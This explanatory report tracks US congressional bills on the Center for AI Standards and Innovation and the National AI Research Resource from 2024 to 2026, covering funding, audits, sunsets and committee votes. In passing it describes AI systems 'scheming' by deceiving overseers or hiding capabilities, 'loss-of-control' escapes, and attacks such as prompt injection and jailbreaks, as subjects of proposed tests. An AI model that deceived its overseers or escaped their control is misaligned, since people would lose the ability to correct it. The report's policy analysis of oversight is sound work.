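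If the Senate's 2024 bill had become law, Lutnick would have needed an act of Congress to rename the institute, but he could probably have made most of the other changes without one. The committee had already narrowed the text to "reliable and secure" AI, and nothing in it would have stopped the department from giving the institute extra work on Chinese models.

### A CREATE AI Act that relies on donations

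The NAIRR pilot kept growing during the change of administration. By April 2025 it had supported more than 340 research projects, up from the first 35 in May 2024, with contributions from 14 federal agencies and 26 outside partners. But in May 2024 NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had told FedScoop that the agency needed more money to maintain its efforts. He estimated that it could run the pilot projects for "a year, maybe more".

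Jay Obernolte, who had led the House AI task force, and Don Beyer, a Democratic member of the task force, introduced a new CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, on March 26, 2025, and announced it on March 31. Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) presented the bill as a way to keep the National AI Research Resource going despite the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI.

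The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is closer to the original 2023 bill than to the version the House committee approved in 2024. As in the 2023 bill, NSF would have to create NAIRR within a year, whether or not its director considered the pilot a success, and the White House science office would lead a steering subcommittee with power to approve the operating plan. The bill also restores the clause reserving "a significant percentage" of computing time for research on safety, privacy and similar subjects. It includes a provision from the Senate's 2024 version that would let the program keep its user fees.

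The 2023 bill listed civil rights among the subjects of its ethics reviews and the research topics it favored, and called for outreach to groups underrepresented in science. The 2025 bill dropped civil rights from both lists and called only for outreach "to increase participation in STEM fields". The sponsors were presumably trying to avoid a fight with an administration that opposed diversity programs. However, they left "civil rights" in a heading, and the bill's findings still cite "insufficient diversity" among AI researchers as a problem.

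#### Who would pay

The House committee had voted in 2024 to authorize $430 million a year. H.R. 2385 authorizes no specific sum. Instead, it adds a one-sentence funding section that allows NAIRR to accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". Personal property means anything other than land and buildings, so a company could donate servers as well as time on its cloud.

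Contributions from federal agencies come under a clause separate from the new section, and the 2023 bill already contained that clause. CRA mistakenly described the new section as covering donations from agencies too.

Obernolte and Beyer argued that donated resources would let NAIRR succeed "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". Partners would contribute existing computing, data, storage, models and teaching tools. The argument was practical in the spring of 2025, when the administration's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting spending across the government and a bill asking for $430 million a year would have been easy to oppose.

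CRA replied that donations were unlikely to make up for a lack of federal money. NSF would have to cover any gap while facing possible cuts to its own budget and staff. CRA asked its members to consider whether running NAIRR on those terms was prudent.

The bill's wording supports CRA's warning. As in the 2023 text, NSF would have to establish NAIRR even if Congress provided no new money.

The sums donated to the pilot also support CRA's position. If Nvidia and Microsoft repeated their initial pledges every year, those pledges would cover about 13% of what the 2023 task force wanted to spend annually on resources. Cloud credits cannot pay the operator's staff, although cash donations could.

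Agency contributions save less than the sponsors' argument implies. When the Energy Department lends time on a supercomputer, taxpayers have already paid for the machine, and the department has less time left for its own scientists. This can still be a good use of the machine, but it does not add to total federal computing.

Still, donations had helped the pilot reach hundreds of projects, and larger gifts were possible. Later in 2025, Nvidia agreed to provide $77 million for a project to build open AI models for science, alongside $75 million from NSF, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Nvidia's share was more than twice its pledge to the NAIRR pilot. But because the money was for one project with a defined product, and NSF paid almost half the cost, it is weak evidence that companies would fund a general service whose users they did not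 choose.

The bill also has few safeguards against donors' influence. NAIRR would have to publish the "categories of sources" of its resources, but not the donors' names. The bill keeps the 2023 bill's closed advisory committees, on which companies could sit. It has none of the donor rules that the Senate's 2024 AISI bill set for its foundation.

MeriTalk (2025) reported that NAIRR would run on donations "instead of requiring new Federal funding", but under the bill Congress could still appropriate money for it.

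### The AI Action Plan

CRA expected the bill's prospects to depend partly on the administration's upcoming AI plan. The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has the full text. The plan assigns work to both bodies, but it includes no request for Congress to write either into law and no funding amount for them.

By a count of the text, 17 of the plan's recommendations mention CAISI. The most important would have it:

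- lead evaluations of the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers;
- examine rivals' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behavior;
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party "talking points", and publish the results where appropriate;
- help other agencies evaluate the AI systems they use.

CAISI would also help the Defense Department's research agency with a program on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), control and resistance to attack. The plan says that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, a point AI safety researchers had been making for years. The administration had therefore kept much of the safety agenda without calling it that.

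The plan covers NAIRR more briefly. It recommends working with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the pilot, and building "a lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability". It also recommends involving the pilot in efforts to create a financial market for computing, so that academics and startups could buy it without long contracts. Although no statute had established NAIRR, NSF later announced a NAIRR Operations Center, a step toward the central operator in the 2023 plan.

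"Lean" describes H.R. 2385 better than it describes the task force's $2.6 billion proposal. The plan still settled an important question for Republicans, because it showed that a president of their own party now wanted NAIRR to continue.

#### A new Republican argument

In 2024, Ted Cruz opposed the AISI bill as an extension of Biden's policy. After July 2025, a Republican could argue that writing the two bodies into law would carry out Trump's policy and help the US compete with China. Obernolte had already made the argument about China for NAIRR at a hearing in April, where he said it would help researchers build AI systems that "embody our values rather than those of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party (Dille).

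At another hearing, in January 2026, Obernolte said that the Action Plan shared many of the task force's aims and that Congress should codify both bodies. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, he said the task force had called in 2024 for "codifying" NAIRR but for "strengthening the science of AI evaluation and standards", so it apparently did not recommend a law for AISI.

His main argument for codifying CAISI was continuity. He told the hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create a new agency, and that AISI and CAISI shared many functions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that codifying the center was an "important part of the larger AI agenda", according to MeriTalk.

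Obernolte and Kratsios seem to have wanted somewhat different things from CAISI. Obernolte valued its evaluations of AI models and said they would help create a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries. Kratsios wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. A bill could include both, but Obernolte's reason for wanting evaluations was close to what Cruz had feared in 2024, that a testing body would lead to regulation.

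The administration's support could also make a statute seem less urgent. Lutnick had changed CAISI's name and mission without Congress, and NSF was expanding the NAIRR pilot. Republicans who were happy with the results had little to gain right away from a law that would limit what else their own officials could change, though they would benefit from it under a later president with different views.

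### A testing program at the Energy Department

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would create a much stronger testing body outside NIST. FedScoop contrasted the bill with Trump's move away from Biden's emphasis on safety.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to start an evaluation program. The program would cover AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold Biden had used for reporting. Developers of these systems would have to take part.

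| | CAISI after June 2025 | Energy Department program in S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Statute, if enacted |
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory above the computing threshold |
| Access to a model | Whatever the developer agrees to | Code, training data and the model's learned parameters, on request |
| Evaluations | Unclassified | Classified |
| Penalty for refusing | None | No deployment, and a fine of at least $1 million a day |
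| End date | None | Seven years after enactment, unless Congress renews it |

Testers would look for potential weaponization, threats to infrastructure and "loss-of-control" scenarios, in which a system escapes its operators' limits or pursues goals they did not intend. They would also look for "scheming", which the bill defines as deceiving the people in charge, for instance by hiding what the system can do.

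Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasted this compulsory program with the existing voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute had complained in 2024 that a developer with a worrying model could decline to submit it, and S. 2938 would remove that option. But the bill does not let the department block a model for poor test results. A developer that took part and handed over what the department asked for could still release its system after receiving a report on the risks and recommended precautions.

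Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", up to "potential nationalization".

S. 2938 does not mention CAISI, so the government could have had two bodies testing the same models. The Energy Department already had classified laboratories for such work. NIST has long worked with companies on voluntary standards, and companies might share less with it if they saw it as part of a system of fines. But a voluntary program gives the public little protection from a developer that has something to hide. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. A year earlier, he had opposed a bill with far weaker requirements.

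### Why neither body's bill got a vote

By the end of 2025, sponsors had reintroduced a version of only one of the four 2024 bills, as H.R. 2385.

| Bill | Status at the end of 2025 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act, House | In committee since March 26 | Committee vote in June 2026 |
| CREATE AI Act, Senate | Not reintroduced | Introduced in April 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, Senate | Not reintroduced | Revived in February 2026 |
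| House bill for CAISI | Not introduced | Still "forthcoming" in January 2026 |

Todd Young's office told FedScoop in spring 2025 that he was still revising the Senate CREATE AI Act and could not say when it would be ready. He and his partners did not introduce it until April 29, 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. Young had also promised the AISI bill for 2025, but it was not introduced until February 2026.

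Sponsors of an AISI bill had good reason to wait. They did not know until June whether the institute would survive or what the administration would call it, or until late July what the White House wanted it to do. A bill written in March might have codified a name and mission that Lutnick soon discarded.

That explanation is less convincing for the House NAIRR bill, which was ready in March and had industry support. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) shows no action on it between its referral to the House Science Committee and the markup 15 months later. The committee had time for other bills in 2025, and again approved one directing NIST to support standards for screening synthetic DNA orders. Obernolte chaired the subcommittee on research and technology, and in the spring he had been "really optimistic" that his bill would become law.

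The committee may have been holding the NAIRR bill for a larger package. Its staff wrote in January 2026 that Obernolte's hearing on the Action Plan would inform work on renewing the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the bill would amend.

Meanwhile, the main fight over AI in Congress was whether to override state laws. Roll Call reported that attempts in 2025 failed because members of both parties defended the states' authority. In December Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to restrict some federal funding to those states. He also told Kratsios and David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to draft recommendations for a national standard.

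The dispute involved some of the same people as the research bills. Obernolte wanted Congress to define a "federal lane" and a "state lane" for AI regulation. Zoe Lofgren, who had supported both 2024 House bills, thought Trump's order was unconstitutional and opposed overriding state laws when Congress had passed no protections of its own. A bill for CAISI or NAIRR did not have to settle the dispute, but members who wanted a federal AI law had a reason to save popular provisions for that law.

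## 2026: what the new bills would write into law

Todd Young introduced a new Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952, on February 26, 2026. It was the first bill to write AISI into law since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. By late June, members of Congress had written three more texts on CAISI or NAIRR, and a rewritten CREATE AI Act was before a House committee. The texts differ on how much power CAISI should have, how long the law establishing it should stay in effect and who should pay for NAIRR.

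### S. 3952: the Senate's CAISI bill

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) has the same four original sponsors as the 2024 bill: Republicans Young and Marsha Blackburn, and Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. With Republicans now in the majority, Young replaced Cantwell as lead sponsor.

Senator Todd Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* that the new version reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of CAISI. This answered Ted Cruz's complaint that the 2024 bill extended Biden's approach.

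The bill keeps the five parts of the 2024 version, but CAISI would now develop the voluntary standards and evaluations. Possible prize topics include quantum computing, ship propulsion and fentanyl detection.

The sponsors had mostly stopped talking about a safety institute, but one heading in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* still describes the bill as authorizing "the NIST AI Safety Institute". The sentence below it uses the new name. Cantwell said the bill would help people use AI "in a safe and secure manner". Young talked about American values and leadership.

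Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, praised the bill for matching the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill's testing infrastructure and its consortium on "AI safety best practices".

### S. 4441: the Senate's NAIRR bill

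On April 29, Young introduced the Senate's CREATE AI Act with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker, according to the U.S. Senate's *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2026). The same four senators sponsored the 2023 bill, and here too Young replaced a Democrat as lead sponsor. Chuck Schumer and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, joined later, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. That made three sponsors from each party.

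This bill's sponsors were more willing to talk about safety. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, lists advancing "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI research first among NAIRR's purposes. Heinrich wanted to "rein in" AI's potential harms. Rounds said the bill would help NAIRR meet the goals of Trump's Action Plan.

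Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made the strongest safety argument, saying NAIRR would support "the alignment research needed to prevent the loss of control" over very capable systems. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. NAIRR could support this work without a special rule, but the wording of the law determines whether safety researchers get computing time ahead of others.

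### The Great American AI Act: a regulator's assistant

In early June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) runs to more than 260 pages and covers both bodies, jobs, education and cybersecurity, among other subjects. Press coverage focused on its plan to override state AI laws for three years, as in Kelley (2026), *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

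The draft lists 27 duties for CAISI. Some would bring back work that Lutnick left out in 2025, such as methods for labeling AI-generated content. Others, such as listing occupations that need more training, have little to do with testing models. The largest new duty is to license the organizations that would audit leading AI developers.

#### How the audits would work

The draft applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that has trained one, or started to, counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The audits would work as follows:

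1. An organization applies to CAISI for a license. It has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests and methods.
2. Within a year of enactment, each large frontier developer hires a licensed auditor. Audits follow every six months.
3. The developer gives the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own published safety framework, and whether its precautions are adequate.
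4. The auditor reports to CAISI. The company has 30 days after the audit to file its own account of the findings and its response.
5. CAISI can order further audits, refer problems to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke an auditor's license.

CAISI would license auditors rather than audit every company itself, which could let a small office oversee a large industry. But each developer would choose its own auditor, as public companies choose their financial auditors, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The draft's main safeguard against this is CAISI's power to revoke licenses.

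The auditors would also have to apply a difficult standard. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can reliably measure either the benefits or the risk, and a model with large expected benefits could pass with a larger risk of disaster.

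A separate section would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, and each day would count as a new violation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that still thought the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

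One clause in the draft could undermine enforcement. It bars governments from using information "to regulate an activity" of a company if the company shared that information with CAISI under CAISI's list of duties. Reviewing audit results is on that list, so a developer could argue that regulators may not use its audit papers. The drafters probably did not intend this, because they also told CAISI to refer audit findings for enforcement.

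#### Money that Congress would not have to appropriate

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 through 2029. It would also let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers, up to the cost of its work, and spend them "without further appropriation". No other 2026 bill or draft would give CAISI its own income. Once the fee rules were in place, CAISI could keep working even if Congress appropriated nothing, but it would depend on payments from the companies it was supposed to help oversee.

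The section on CAISI would expire three years after enactment. The first audits would not be due for a year, which would leave time for only about four rounds.

#### NAIRR in the same package

The draft also contains a full version of the CREATE AI Act, which largely follows Obernolte's 2025 bill. Like that bill, it provides for donations from companies and does not authorize a specific amount of funding.

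In the draft, the clause reserving computing time for safety, privacy and similar research now covers only the safety and security of AI systems and other projects "in the public interest". The draft also opens NAIRR to any company less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, whether or not it has received federal funding. A young AI company with billions of dollars in private investment could therefore apply for publicly supported computing.

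The package would have given NAIRR and CAISI a chance to pass as part of a larger deal. It also borrowed the testbeds, prize competitions, public datasets and alliances from the Senate's CAISI bill, along with the audits of "temporary fellows" that Cruz had added in 2024. But it tied these fairly popular proposals to the fights over state laws and mandatory audits. Two weeks later Obernolte introduced a separate CAISI bill without the licensing role. The mandatory audits got their own bill in July, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

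### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18. His original cosponsors were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chaired the House Science Committee. The bill later had six Republican sponsors, counting Obernolte, and two Democratic ones, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*. Zoe Lofgren, who had helped introduce the 2024 House bill, was not an original sponsor.

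The *AI Security and Innovation Act* would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The drafters had not fully settled on this name, as a line for the table of contents still has "Standards". The heading of the main section, "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", comes from the 2024 bill.

The word "safety" does not appear in H.R. 9363. In 2024, the committee's chair said the center in the House bill at the time would research AI "robustness, resilience and safety", according to Hendrix's transcript. The new bill gives the center three broad tasks: measuring risks to national and economic security, helping companies and agencies share information about those risks, and keeping the United States ahead in AI. Obernolte still used the word "safety" in his discussion draft from the same month, which has CAISI advise the president on it.

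#### A duty to create the center

The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the center in NIST and three months to appoint a director, who would not need Senate confirmation. Unlike the 2024 House bill, H.R. 9363 does not make the center conditional on available money, and it requires the director to carry out the listed duties. If Congress provided no new money, NIST would have to pay for the center from its existing budget.

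The director would also have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This access could matter more than some of the formal duties, since a center inside NIST is several levels below the officials who set that policy.

#### Voluntary tests, some of them classified

The first duty concerns security. The director would evaluate and improve defenses against seven threats:

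- malicious code hidden in saved model files;
- tampering with a model;
- leaks of data;
- prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read;
- extraction, in which someone copies a model, for example by studying its answers;
- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards;
- attacks through suppliers.

Most of these are things people do to a model. The list omits models that deceive their operators or resist their control, although the discussion draft includes evading control among catastrophic risks. The director could still study such behavior under a clause allowing any other action the center's work requires, but would have no specific duty to do so.

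Companies could sign voluntary agreements to have their most advanced systems tested for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some of the tests would be classified. Lutnick's 2025 instructions had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, but a realistic test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may require secret information.

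The director would have to evaluate leading American AI systems, something existing law does not specifically require. But if a developer refused to sign an agreement, the center could test only the systems it could get in other ways, such as products already on the market.

#### Foreign models

The center would also evaluate advanced systems from "foreign adversaries", a term the bill defines by citing a defense law that names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would look for security flaws and "malign foreign activity", and compare the countries' progress on key capabilities. Testers would not need the foreign developers' consent, because they can download openly released models or use public services. An annual report to Congress would include the comparison and a forecast of new capabilities that could affect national security.

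The director could work with similar institutes in other countries, but not with one in an adversary country. This would rule out direct cooperation with a Chinese counterpart, even on shared risks such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.

#### Who decides which systems count

Many of the duties apply to a "covered frontier system". The bill gives the director 180 days to publish a definition of that term based on what a system can do, and lets the director update it later. The discussion draft would instead write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into law.

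A fixed threshold lets companies tell in advance whether they have crossed it, but it can go out of date as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing. A flexible definition avoids that problem but gives an appointed official a lot of discretion. Under H.R. 9363, the choice between them would matter little at first, since a covered company would have no new obligations. It would matter more if a later Congress wrote mandatory rules using the same definition.

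#### Secrecy and the ban on regulation

Information that a developer gave the center would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could not publish it without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the related activity. The Future of Life Institute called a similar clause in the 2024 House bill "highly risky".

The bill also lets the director publish evaluations. Like the 2024 Senate bill, it does not specify whether a test result counts as information the company provided. If test results do count, the center could publish what it found in a Chinese model it had downloaded, but would need permission to publish what it found in an unreleased American one. The public could then learn more about the flaws of foreign systems than of domestic ones.

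H.R. 9363 gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and another clause denies new regulatory power to every other agency. The discussion draft, by contrast, would have CAISI write rules and license auditors.

#### Fifteen experts

The Commerce Secretary could appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the usual federal hiring rules, and pay them up to the vice president's salary. AI companies pay far more than normal government salaries, so the center would probably use these posts for its most specialized testers. The discussion draft sets no limit on such appointments and would remove an existing limit of 15 for NIST as a whole.

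The sponsors seem to have meant the limit to cover only the specially paid experts, because another paragraph in the same subsection lets the Secretary appoint other staff "as the Secretary determines necessary". But the bill allows "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection", which, read literally, could limit all appointments under the bill to 15. A court or agency lawyer might well reject that reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by changing "subsection" to "paragraph".

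#### A study of moving the center

The Secretary may study whether to move the center from NIST to another Commerce Department agency or make it an agency of its own. The study, which would be optional and have no deadline, could also recommend more powers and money.

The discussion draft instead directed the Secretary to establish CAISI without placing it in NIST, perhaps because an agency built around voluntary standards is poorly suited to house a licensing body. H.R. 9363 keeps the center in NIST but leaves the department room to reconsider that placement.

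#### Six years of money for a five-year law

H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. All of the center's statutory provisions would end five years after enactment, so the center could not use all six years in full, whenever the bill is enacted. The 2024 House bill authorized $10 million for a single year.

If the president signed the bill on January 2, 2027, the day before the 119th Congress ends, the center's law would expire on January 2, 2032. Fiscal 2032 begins on October 1, 2031, so the law would cover only about three months of it. At a steady rate of spending, the center would use about $5 million of that year's $20 million, leaving $15 million with no authorized center to fund. The law would also take effect three months into fiscal 2027.

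| Fiscal year | Months the law would be in force | Spending at $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9 | $15 million |
| 2028–2031 | 48 | $80 million |
| 2032 | 3 | $5 million |
| Total | 60 | $100 million |

In practice, the bill would support about $100 million of work. Appropriators could provide the full $20 million for fiscal 2027, and the center could spend it faster, but the difference would be small. The drafters may have listed six years because a five-year period nearly always overlaps six fiscal years. The discussion draft avoids the problem. If it became law on the same day, its three years of money would run out in September 2029, about three months before CAISI's section expired.

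The sunset matters more than the $15 million. Congress could keep funding the center after January 2032, because an appropriation carries its own authorization. But the center's duties, special hiring power and confidentiality rule would lapse. Companies would then have to rely on older laws to protect secrets they had shared in 2031, which might make them more cautious about sharing as the date approached.

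House Republican leaders did not require such a strict sunset. Their protocols would have allowed the sponsors to end the funding authorization alone. Even the 2024 House bill would have given the center six years.

### What the committee's substitute changed

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, keeps the $20 million, the limit of 15 and the five-year sunset. The committee called its changes "conforming and technical" in *Full Committee Markup*, the record of the June 25 meeting at which it approved the bill, but some go further than that.

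The most important change replaces "covered frontier system" with "covered artificial intelligence system". The new definition would cover systems "with national or economic security implications", so a less advanced model that runs part of the power grid could qualify. The director would also have to write the definition in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency. The center could therefore examine more kinds of system, but would have less control over which ones qualified.

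Other changes are narrower:

- A developer located in an adversary country could not sign a testing agreement, though the center would still evaluate its systems.
- The center would no longer have a duty to publish standards, and would not have to consult AI developers before doing so. It would instead seek advice from companies, including small businesses, as well as academics and nonprofits.
- Its publications would go through NIST's internal review where practicable.
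- The director would still have no regulatory power, but the clause denying new power to every other agency is gone.

Three adopted amendments brought back some of the subjects that safety researchers care about. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for testing AI agents, which take "self-directed actions" toward a user's goal. Foushee's amendment added work on explaining how models reach their outputs. An amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, added "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the risks that voluntary tests could cover. AI that does AI research on its own could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise.

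Foushee also offered and then withdrew an amendment that would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of security threats, along with work on child safety. The list covers attacks on models better than harmful behavior by the models themselves, and the two new terms would have filled that gap.

### Two plans for NAIRR

The committee also rewrote the CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385. A Republican led the bill, but it had 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) removes much of the structure that the 2023 task force designed, including the steering subcommittee, the program office and the advisory committees. NSF's director would oversee NAIRR and "may" hire an outside operator. The Senate's S. 4441 keeps a program office and calls for a competition to choose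 the operator.

The substitute also restores the committee's 2024 condition that NSF's director must first find the pilot "successful", again without defining success. It identifies the pilot by citing Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110.

#### Money and donations

The House substitute does not authorize a specific sum, although in 2024 the same committee voted for $430 million a year. Young's office also gave no figure when it announced S. 4441. Both bills keep the optional fees and free tier of earlier versions.

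Obernolte's 2025 bill expressly allowed cash donations. The substitute drops that section and has NSF seek "in-kind contributions", such as computing time and data. Without cash donations, NSF or other agencies would have to pay the operator's staff. The substitute also restores a clause allowing other federal agencies to provide resources or pay for them, and tells NIST and the Energy Department to support NAIRR where practicable. S. 4441 would also draw on federal, state and nonfederal partners, according to PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act*, a summary of the bill.

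#### Who could use it

Both bills would serve broadly the same groups as the 2023 bill. The House substitute keeps the old federal-funding rule for small businesses, so it would exclude many of the startups that the discussion draft would have let in.

The substitute's rule on foreign ties could exclude many more people than earlier versions, which barred individuals who worked for certain foreign governments. Under the substitute, a qualifying institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Several American universities run campuses or joint programs there. Read literally, the clause could deny NAIRR access to everyone at those universities, including people with no connection to the Chinese program. NSF might interpret the clause more narrowly, but the text does not expressly let the agency grant exceptions.

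NSF would also have to ensure that NAIRR's staff were US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, though foreign doctoral students could use its computers.

#### Computing time for safety research

The House substitute reserves no computing time for safety research and gives it no priority. NSF would review NAIRR's resources for concerns about ethics, privacy, security, safety, civil rights and civil liberties, and train new users in similar subjects. The substitute restores "civil rights", which the 2025 bill had dropped from its lists. These provisions would not help a safety researcher compete with other applicants for computing time.

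S. 4441's sponsors promised to advance safe and trustworthy AI, but neither their announcement nor ASME's summary mentions reserved hours. The Senate committee had already removed that priority from the 2024 bill. Of the 2026 texts on NAIRR, the discussion draft has the clearest commitment to safety research.

### The 2026 texts compared

In April, Ted Lieu, Obernolte's partner on the House AI task force, wrote another broad bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its first title covers standards, testing and evaluations. A dash in the table means that the sponsors' announcement or the bill's outline gives no information on that point.

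| Text | Date in 2026 | Sponsors | Body and main provisions | Authorized money | End date | Approach to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | February 26 | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats at introduction | CAISI at NIST; testbeds, prizes, datasets and alliances | — | — | Voluntary standards and evaluations |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Text dated April 21 | Lieu (Democrat) | Broad package, including standards and testing | — | — | — |
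| S. 4441, CREATE AI Act | April 29 | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | NAIRR at NSF, with a program office and outside operator | — | — | "Safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI as a purpose |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft), CAISI part | Text dated June 2 | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | CAISI in the Commerce Department; licenses auditors of large developers | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | 3 years after enactment | Mandatory audits for catastrophic risk |
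| Great American AI Act (discussion draft), NAIRR part | Text dated June 2 | Same | NAIRR at NSF within a year; accepts cash donations | No figure | None | Reserved computing time for safety and security research |
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act, as introduced | June 18 | 6 Republicans, 2 Democrats | Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST; voluntary tests of frontier systems | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | 5 years after enactment | Framed as security; "safety" does not appear |
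| H.R. 9363, committee substitute | Text dated June 22 | Same | Same center; other agencies help define covered systems | Same | Same | Same, with agents, interpretability and autonomous AI research added by amendment |
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act, committee substitute | Text dated June 22 | 9 Republicans, 26 Democrats | NAIRR at NSF if its director finds the pilot successful; in-kind contributions | No figure | None | Safety reviews of resources; no reserved computing time |

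## June to December 2026: unanimous committee votes and the obstacles after them

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, 2026, a week after Jay Obernolte introduced it. At the same meeting, the committee approved the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) by the same margin. These were recorded votes, unlike the voice votes the committee had used for the 2024 versions. But the House had not voted on either bill when it left Washington in September to campaign, and neither had become law by early December.

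### What the committee agreed on

The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills that day, eight of them unanimously. H.R. 9363 and H.R. 2385 each got 29 votes, while some of the other bills got 35. The missing members had probably just stepped out, since two other bills also got 29.

Democrats proposed all three amendments that members added to H.R. 9363, which covered AI agents, interpretability and automated AI research. Each passed by voice vote. President Trump's AI Action Plan had also recommended work on interpretability. The committee described the center's task on automated research as "evaluating and assessing trends", which would give the government its own information on a subject it otherwise learns about mainly from AI companies.

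The committee made one change to its rewritten CREATE AI Act, at the request of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The change would require NAIRR's resources to be interoperable, or able to work together. This would help researchers because the computers and data would come from many different providers.

Some of the other bills would give NIST work dropped from earlier plans for AISI and CAISI. H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary program to collect reports of AI flaws and failures, similar to the harmful-incident tracking that the Senate committee cut from its AISI bill in 2024. H.R. 8893 would have NIST support research on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left off CAISI's list of duties in 2025. So Republicans on the committee were willing to support much of AISI's original agenda as separate, voluntary NIST programs. But if Congress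 passed all of these bills without new money, NIST would have to spread its existing budget over more work.

### Why Obernolte withdrew his amendments

Obernolte offered an amendment to raise his own bill's authorization from $20 million a year to $100 million, ten times the most Congress had let CAISI spend in fiscal 2026. He called the lower sum "insufficient" for everything CAISI would have to do, according to Roll Call. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed and that the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor.

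He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 specially hired experts, again because the right number was unclear. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew a funding amendment.

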